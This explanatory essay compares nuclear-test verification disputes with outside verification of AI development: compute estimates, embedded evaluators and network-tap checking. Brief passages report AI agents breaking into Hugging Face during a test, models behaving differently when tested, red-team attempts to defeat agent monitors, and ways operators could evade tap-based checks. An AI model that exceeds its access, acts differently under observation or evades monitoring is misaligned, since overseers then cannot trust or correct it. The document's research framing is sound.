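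Data from KEV also helped identify the type of event. At high frequencies, explosions in this region produce stronger P waves, relative to their S waves, than earthquakes do. The August event had relatively weak P waves, like an earthquake. Richards and Kim had no earthquake record from KEV for comparison, so they relied on earlier studies for what an earthquake should look like.

An aftershock occurred nearby about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but any that followed a small nuclear explosion on Novaya Zemlya would have been too weak to detect. The waves also resembled those of an earthquake in the same sea on 1 August 1986. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American, British, Norwegian and Canadian specialists reached a strong consensus that the event was a small earthquake.

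### How the US government got it wrong

Smith's front-page Washington Post article, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (1997), reconstructed the government's mistake from interviews with officials. The CIA already had grounds for suspicion. Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited the test site, and satellite photographs showed crews lowering equipment into the ground, with cables running to nearby buildings. One analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. On 14 August AFTAC sent a plane to look for radioactivity downwind of the site, but it found none. The seismic event then occurred close to 5 a.m. local time at the test site, and past Russian tests had also taken place close to the hour.

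On 18 August a CIA-led committee of about ten specialists reviewed the seismic data. They discarded the signals from the Russian and Swedish stations, which they considered badly calibrated, and concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert sent to policymakers left out this uncertainty, placing the event firmly at the site and giving the coordinates of an old Russian test. Intelligence officials later told Smith they could not explain the error.

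The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador. On 27 August the government released a statement that "a seismic event with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the Russian test range. The next day, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997) reports, Russia's atomic energy minister replied that it had been an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea. Officials moved toward his explanation slowly and not all together:

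| Date in 1997 | Official position |
|---|---|
| Early September | The CIA-led committee concludes in a classified report that the event was at sea and unconnected with the activity at the test site. |
| By 19 September | A classified Air Force study calls the event most likely a small earthquake, according to Nilsen (1997). |
| Late September | Officials still describe it in public as "unresolved" or open to other interpretations. |
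| 17 October | Robert Bell of the National Security Council calls it "more likely than not explosive". A senior Pentagon official says he personally thinks it was an earthquake. |
| 4 November | The CIA announces that the event was almost certainly not nuclear. |

The announcement came 80 days after the event. In its *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), the CIA attributed the announcement to a panel of four experts. The agency's director had convened the panel after questions from inside and outside the government, so the outside critics had some effect. But the CIA also said that experts could not tell with certainty from the seismic data whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the panel members, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith two weeks earlier that it was unambiguously an earthquake.

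Officials told Smith that they had few records of earlier earthquakes in the area and wanted positive evidence before calling this event an earthquake. Some wondered whether the hull of a nuclear submarine that Russia had dumped in the Kara Sea had collapsed, but that would also have happened more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The CIA added that policymakers expect a quick answer about any possible test. That excuses a hasty first report, but it does not explain why the accusation still stood in October.

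People also used the ambiguity to argue for and against the CTBT, which President Clinton sent to the Senate on 23 September. Some cited the event as proof that nobody could verify the treaty, while a White House official argued that the treaty was needed because it would allow inspections.

Two days after Clinton's submission, the director of the Arlington center was due to present its unclassified analysis at a conference and say that the event was most likely an earthquake. Defense Department officials objected, and the official in charge withdrew the talk. He told Smith he did so because of timing and a lack of review, but other officials privately called it censorship. The department could not withdraw the KEV recordings or prevent Richards and Kim from publishing them.

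Richards returned to the subject in a 2026 seminar hosted by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. He had worked for the US arms control agency under Presidents Reagan and Clinton and had helped negotiate the CTBT. According to the program, he discussed what happens when policymakers are hostile to a firm technical conclusion and "seek to make up their own reality". That description seems too harsh for much of what happened in 1997. The record is consistent with an honest mistake that officials were slow to retract, and Bell was apparently repeating what his own advisers had told him. The withdrawn talk is better evidence for Richards's view.

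The CIA's panel agreed that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August. Russia said they involved no nuclear fission. The United States had done similar experiments in Nevada that summer, after rejecting a proposal to let international observers watch. Outsiders could not check either government's account, because experiments of this kind release too little energy for distant stations to record.

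### Did North Korea test in 2010?

Scientists outside government can make mistaken accusations too. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer (2012), an atmospheric scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, proposed that North Korea had tested in secret between its announced tests of 2009 and 2013. His evidence was radioactive material in the air.

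A nuclear explosion produces several radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. They decay at different known rates, so scientists can use their proportions to estimate when the explosion happened. Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected xenon and its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. De Geer argued that the measurements fitted a small test on 11 May. According to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, his full theory involved two tests, in April and May, with yields of 50 to 200 tons of TNT.

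He had found a real puzzle, since other experts who had examined the Russian and Japanese measurements could not explain them. Some radiochemists reviewed his paper and agreed with it. But Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, objected in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that the theory was extremely artificial, because it required two undetected explosions in the same chamber about a month apart. One of the radiochemists thought a single explosion fitted the data better, but had to dismiss some xenon readings to reach that conclusion. A follow-up article, *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, reported that the dates calculated from xenon and from airborne particles had barely agreed.

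Seismologists could also test De Geer's theory, because an explosion of 50 tons or more should shake the ground. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched seismic recordings from the five days in 2010 that mattered most to his scenarios and found no explosion.

The strength of this result depends on how the bomb was placed. Seismologists can use the recording of a known explosion as a template and search for weaker signals of the same shape. Two experts at Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, whose 2020 report Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, quotes, thought that this could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at a known test site. An explosion of 50 to 200 tons packed tightly in the rock would have been far above that limit. In a large cavity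 in hard rock, the signal would shrink by a factor of about 20 to 40:

- 50 tons would look like 1.25 to 2.5 tons.
- 200 tons would look like 5 to 10 tons.

The search is therefore strong evidence against an ordinary test at the known site, but weaker evidence against a muffled one, especially at the lower end of De Geer's range.

Other researchers checked De Geer's reasoning about the weather. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used a computer model of the atmosphere to follow the radioactive material from possible sources in North Korea. The debate continued in 2015, when Lewis rejected De Geer's claim, two other analysts considered the evidence inconclusive, and De Geer defended himself in 38 North. De Geer had published enough of his data and reasoning for critics to dispute individual steps, which the US government had not done in 1997.

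### The 2026 accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions. The official text of the speech, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026), gives only one test date, 22 June 2020. DiNanno said China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang describes the speech as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its CTBT obligations. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

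The same day, the treaty organization (CTBTO) responded that its International Monitoring System had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. But DiNanno had not given a time, a place or a magnitude, so nobody knew which signal to examine.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added on 17 February that the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75. PS23, a treaty station at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, recorded the signal several hundred kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw told an audience in Washington there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

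The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its system had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said the system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that both events were far below that level. It could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. This is consistent with the organization's first statement, because the system had detected the events but could not identify them.

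The organization also published coordinates that put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. One theory is that the first signal came from an explosion and the second from the collapse of the cavity it created, but both would have happened in the same place. Either the calculated locations are wrong by tens of kilometres, which is possible with such weak signals, or the events were unrelated.

### What outside experts found

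Before Yeaw gave a time, outsiders had to search the whole day. Lewis found no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake catalogs. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, which they considered unlikely to be related. These searches were weak evidence against a test, because catalogs usually leave out faint signals recorded by only one station, and the images covered only part of the site.

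In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of the treaty organization's recordings with templates from 76 earlier events. He found 30 events in western China and the surrounding area, 12 of them on 22 June. The organization's reviewed bulletin listed only one, at 10:38 GMT, the same time as the magnitude 4.1 event in the catalogs. Kitov thought this event was too strong to be the alleged test.

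Twenty of the 30 events happened between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. GMT, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test, and analysts had not yet reviewed them. His study shows how many small events the routine bulletin misses, but it could not rule out a test, because a template finds only signals that resemble it. Kitov's templates came from ordinary events in the bulletin, probably earthquakes and mining blasts, so a muffled nuclear explosion in a new place might not have matched any of them.

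NORSAR independently found the 9:18 signal. It reported on 19 February that the P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which can indicate an explosion. In 1997, the same kind of comparison had pointed toward an earthquake. But NORSAR could not locate the source precisely, and it warned that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern when seismologists have good data from only one station. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the evidence was not conclusive. NORSAR could "neither confirm nor refute" the accusation, which was in effect the same answer as the treaty organization's.

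Even if the event was an explosion, it might not have been nuclear. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), Wright, who had earlier examined the North Korean claim, said that a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal. Mines commonly use that amount. Seismic waves show how much energy went into the rock, but not whether it came from a nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty prohibits.

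The German policy institute SWP makes the best case for the American accusation. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) notes that China has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and has more to gain from new data. China has also built new tunnels and other facilities at Lop Nur. These are good reasons to take the accusation seriously.

SWP's seismic argument is weaker. It describes the two signals as distinct explosions beneath the test site, a claim neither NORSAR nor the CTBTO made. It also multiplies a State Department estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40, assuming that a cavity muffled the explosion, and argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion. But the yield is that large only if someone muffled the explosion, which is part of what SWP needs to prove. Without the cavity, the same signal fits about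 10 tons of ordinary explosives.

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "completely groundless". *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the order just before making his accusation. The claim was therefore politically useful to the American government, but this does not show that it was false. China has not offered another explanation for the signal.

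### How small a test can outsiders find?

The limit depends on where an explosion takes place, how it is set up and what earlier recordings seismologists have for comparison. The following estimates are not all for the same task, since some concern detection and others identification:

| Type of explosion | Approximate limit | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any country, using the treaty system | 500 tons | CTBTO |
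| Novaya Zemlya, packed tightly in rock | 50 tons or perhaps less | Richards and Kim |
| Known test site with templates from earlier explosions | A few tons or less, for detection | Livermore experts, in Liang |
| Novaya Zemlya, fully muffled in a large cavity | A few kilotons | Richards and Kim |

The alleged Chinese test falls in the range where these differences matter. If China set off 300 tons in a cavity in hard rock, the signal would look like that of an unmuffled explosion of 7.5 to 15 tons. In salt, with the seventyfold muffling of the Sterling test, it would look like one of about 4 tons. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock.

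Converting the magnitude to a yield is also uncertain. Richards and Kim equate magnitude 3 with 50 tons at Novaya Zemlya, which would make magnitude 2.75 about 25 tons. The State Department estimates 10 tons, and Wright estimates a few tons. Nobody outside China has published a calibration for very small explosions at the site of the alleged test.

A country that tests in a cavity cannot be sure of escaping notice. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. In hard rock, radioactive gas could still escape through cracks. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that a tester would also have trouble predicting how well the cavity would work.

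Tests below the detection limit can still have military value. According to the Academy, explosions under 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help it improve some warhead designs.

The American government may have better evidence than it has released. Science lists possibilities such as intercepted conversations, photographs of a containment vessel, or radioactive particles that an aircraft collected downwind. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw presented what he called newly declassified details in Geneva on 23 February, but American officials had not said whether they had any of these other kinds of evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot say that the accusation is unfounded, only that the public seismic data do not prove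 it. They also have reason not to accept secret evidence on trust, because in 1997 secret photographs of real activity at the Russian test site helped persuade the CIA that an earthquake was a nuclear test.

The United States is still trying to improve its ability to recognize small nuclear tests. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a muffled nuclear test. The experiment is not evidence of what happened in China in 2020, but it suggests that the government does not consider such tests easy to identify.

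Recordings from stations closer to Lop Nur would help most. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners, and Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant data. He suggested encouraging China to release it. But working with Chinese colleagues to get it may now be dangerous. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China has held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, since November 2024. His supporters say he faces spying charges.

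The CTBT would also let inspectors search the site for a cavity or damaged rock, but only after it enters into force. That still requires ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China.

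## What outsiders can measure about AI development in 2026

Outside experts could not settle the 2026 accusation against China partly because they lacked recordings from stations close to the test site. Outsiders who want to check claims about AI development have a similar problem. They can count much of the hardware, but companies keep secret most of what they do with it.

The hardware matters because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months in a data center. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and some laws use it as a threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

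### The open evidence

Satellite companies sell images detailed enough to show the cooling units on a data center's roof. Local governments publish building permits and completion notices, and utilities and regulators publish some information about grid connections and backup generators. Researchers can use all of this without the owner's cooperation.

Outsiders can also estimate how many chips the manufacturers sell. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* covers only the chips sold each quarter, whose combined computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that slower rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it. Sales estimates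 don't show which chips are training a particular model.

Anyone can pay for access to a public AI model and test it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests into a single score with a margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. The best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Other groups can repeat such tests as long as the company keeps selling access to the same model.

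Tests of public models miss what happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo evaluates AI models and was seeking work inside AI companies when it made this argument, but the break-in supports the argument.

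### How Epoch AI measured a Chinese data center

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI, keeps a public directory of large data centers. One is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared it with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which they consider the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger involved these steps:

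1. Find the buildings that hold AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to pack more than ten times as much power into a given space as the industry average, so they need far more cooling. The buildings in the campus's north zone had few cooling towers or none, so Cottier and Bye excluded them. Four buildings remained.
2. Estimate the power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. The type, size and number of cooling units implied a capacity of 286 megawatts for the four buildings.
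3. Decide which buildings are running. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that they were turning. Three buildings were running by August 2026.
4. Allow for empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's page in the directory, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding district. That reduces 286 megawatts to about 217, close to the 216 that the page forecasts for all four buildings. The three running in August account for 170.
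5. Work out which chips are inside. Epoch AI took its own estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips start work four months after their sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
6. Convert the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast but coarse kind, divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76.

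Cottier and Bye estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of Colossus 2. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000, roughly a factor of two either way. American officials in the 1980s reported a similar uncertainty in their seismic estimates of Soviet test yields, though at 95 percent confidence.

Colossus 2 has a capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times that of Horinger. If the Colossus 2 figure were exactly right, the range for Horinger would be 3 to 12 percent of it, so Horinger is much smaller even if the estimate is badly off. But this compares only one site in each country. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and a search of satellite images could miss others.

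They consider the result plausible because Horinger would account for only about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. This check could have exposed an impossible number, but it uses the same sales estimates as the calculation, so it would not reveal an error in those estimates.

Some parts of the method are easier to test. In September 2026 a local government announced a completion filing for the fourth building, and Epoch AI forecasts that the building will start operating around 22 December. New images can show whether the fans are turning by then, but not which chips are inside.

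### From power to training compute

Suppose researchers know that a data center supplies 100 megawatts to its computers, and want to estimate how large a model its owner could train there in 90 days. Assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training, it averages 40 percent of that peak speed because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. These are all round numbers for illustration.

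- Number of chips: 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 71,000
- Operations per chip each second: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴
- Time: 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.8 million seconds
- Training compute: 71,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This total assumes that every chip works on one model for the full 90 days. Companies also use chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments and check for misuse. If half the chips serve customers, the total falls to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The power reading alone would not reveal the difference, because a chip uses electricity and gives off heat either way.

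*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. In its hypothetical example, 64 percent goes to research on more capable models, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and the rest has other uses or sits idle. But the research share includes many experiments as well as the main training run, which might get only a tenth of the chips.

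| Share of chips training the model | Training compute |
|---|---|
| All | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 64 percent | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Half | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 percent | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The same building could therefore produce a model at more than twice SB 53's threshold or at less than a quarter of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company, which makes the Claude models, allocates its compute. Figures like these could replace the guess in the table's first column, but outsiders cannot derive them from the power supply.

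The type of chip matters too. At Horinger, 170 megawatts for 113,000 chips is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the example. But the site's Huawei chips are slower than the H100. An analyst who knew only the power and assumed H100s would estimate about 121,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Epoch AI did.

The kind of arithmetic can change the answer by another factor of two. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, but only about 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. Outsiders often don't know which kind a company used for each part of its training.

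### Estimates without known cases

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models anywhere.

His colleague Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains in capability to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. Companies usually keep their figures secret from competitors, and he acknowledged that publishing this one had a drawback.

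The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the training that follows a model's first stage of learning from text. Another user pointed out that the largest models could have used more than 10²⁶, since the claim is only about "most" models.

Outsiders could overestimate the computation used in a training run partly because today's data centers are so large. Under the assumptions of the example above, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days and Colossus 2 in less than three. A company with access to sites of this size can train a model below the threshold with a small share of its chips, so its total hardware is weak evidence about any single training run.

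Nobody outside Anthropic can check the statement. It is flattering to the company, which believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. But IT之家 also reports that McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have little reason to recommend that threshold.

The statement tells outsiders which way they erred but not by how much. An upper limit that applies to "most" models is not a value for any one of them. Published values for named models would be much more useful, because researchers could compare them with the estimates they had already made. Here is a made-up example:

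| Model | Outside estimate | Published value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| B | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

The estimates are too high by a factor of about 2.9 on average, calculated on a logarithmic scale as seismologists do with magnitudes. If the same researchers estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for the company's next model, they could correct this to about 1 × 10²⁶. Because the ratios run from 2 to 4, they should also allow for a true value from 0.75 to 1.5 × 10²⁶. Without the published values, they could not remove the error by making more estimates with the same method, because all of them would share it.

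Better still, a company could publish a breakdown giving the number of chips, the days of training and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. Outsiders could then find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

The correction might not work for other companies. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, dividing estimates for their models by 2.9 could make the results too low. The American government made a similar mistake when it applied a formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan. The correction would also go out of date as a company changed its methods, so outsiders would need new values every year or so.

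Kaplan's article also contains Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and lower is better. OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. Outsiders can compare the two trends, but they can't recalculate either one without the unreleased models and the text the companies tested them on.

### Access by permission

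Some outsiders can now see much more because companies have given them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's *Updates* lists these reviews, along with two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents. Both attempts revealed new weaknesses.

In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's case on the risks of AI automating its own research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

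On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR closer access, with six METR employees working in its offices using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some information could help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would therefore study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

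The first results showed how much redaction can limit what outsiders see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

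METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, whereas the US government told the public less about its evidence on Soviet tests. But readers can't judge whether METR weighed the missing evidence correctly.

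OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the access that OpenAI has agreed to.
- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers.
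- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some findings.
- Transluce is the fourth group.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

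Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism seems fair, since each group gets access for an agreed project, but a narrow project can still produce useful evidence.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. The companies are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January.

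A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such certification gives the approved organization a reason to examine a developer closely, but it doesn't require the developer to give the same evidence to anyone else.

### What a second group could re-analyze

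| Evidence | Could a group that no company has selected get it? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, by buying them |
| Epoch AI's calculations for Horinger | Yes, in a public spreadsheet |
| Chip sales | Only the estimates; the manufacturers hold the full records |
| Tests of public models | Yes, while the company still offers the model |
| Training compute and pretraining loss | Only what companies choose to publish |
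| METR's evidence from inside Anthropic | Only the parts that Anthropic did not redact |
| Apollo's evidence from inside OpenAI | Only what Apollo can publish |

A group that doubted the Horinger estimate could buy the images, count the cooling units and change any assumption in the spreadsheet. If it assumed that the racks were full instead of 76 percent full, for example, the estimate for the three running buildings would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of Colossus 2. The group could publish that result without asking Huawei or Epoch AI.

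A group that doubted METR's assessment of Anthropic could criticize the published reasoning, but it could not repeat the analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, considers access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests all important. Repetition would be especially useful here because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

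## Could AI monitoring create an independent community of checkers?

In 2026 two organizations that want governments to monitor AI development cited Project Vela as a precedent. Both mainly want technology that would let rival countries or companies check one another. In citing Vela, neither mentions the public sale of records, which let seismologists outside government check official claims.

### Who wants AI verification, and what they would publish

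Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as inspirations. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it would benefit from a government program like Vela. It wants the parties to agree on a few narrow claims that can be checked from outside, such as that certain chips are only running finished models (inference), not training new ones. Companies would keep everything else secret, including their customers' data and their models' weights (the numbers that training produces). The public would learn little more than whether each claim had passed.

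Amodo was responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter released on 28 July 2026 by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. According to experts cited in Fortune (2026), a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral, government-backed way to confirm that everyone is slowing down. The letter's request does not specify whether anyone would publish the measurements.

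The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, answered the letter with 23 recommendations. One is that DARPA should run a program to build prototypes, citing Project Vela as a precedent. IFP describes Vela as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. That description fits the Vela satellites, but Vela Uniform began four years before the treaty and studied underground tests, which the treaty permitted. This history supports IFP's case better, because Vela Uniform did research for an agreement that governments had not yet reached, and IFP wants the same kind of research for AI.

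IFP is also more willing than Amodo to publish data. It asks AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and what drives their progress. But it opposes a law requiring them to release these figures, and it wants the monitoring devices in data centers to keep sensitive information inside the building.

The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for further research and testing that both countries can trust. The abstract does not mention publishing monitoring data.

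### Record, recompute, compare

The main technique under test takes advantage of the traffic between a data center and the outside world. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data center, which they cannot do with safeguards built into the chips. The method has five steps:

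1. The operator declares each job, including the model, the data and the time it ran.
2. The taps copy all traffic going in and out. A secure device calculates a hash of the traffic and adds the time. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically work backward from it to the original.
3. Later, the checker picks some jobs at random. The operator sends the data for those jobs to a secure group of computers that can release almost nothing except the result.
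4. The checker hashes this data again to confirm that it matches the traffic the taps recorded.
5. The secure computers rerun the jobs and compare the results with the originals.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the device in the second step. The comparison in the last step needs some tolerance, because chips can round numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different answers. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest operators to pass the check, but tight enough that a dishonest one can't hide a small change.

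Checkers can save money by rerunning only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the declared jobs is false and the checker reruns *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the jobs are false, a checker who reran 300 would find at least one false job about 95 percent of the time, even if the data center had run millions. Like the odds against Soviet cheating, this figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the operator could predict which jobs the checker would choose, or had tampered with the taps, the checker might find nothing.

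Rerunning declared jobs also cannot reveal a secret job that sends no traffic past the taps. Engineers are therefore working on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped and to monitor its power use.

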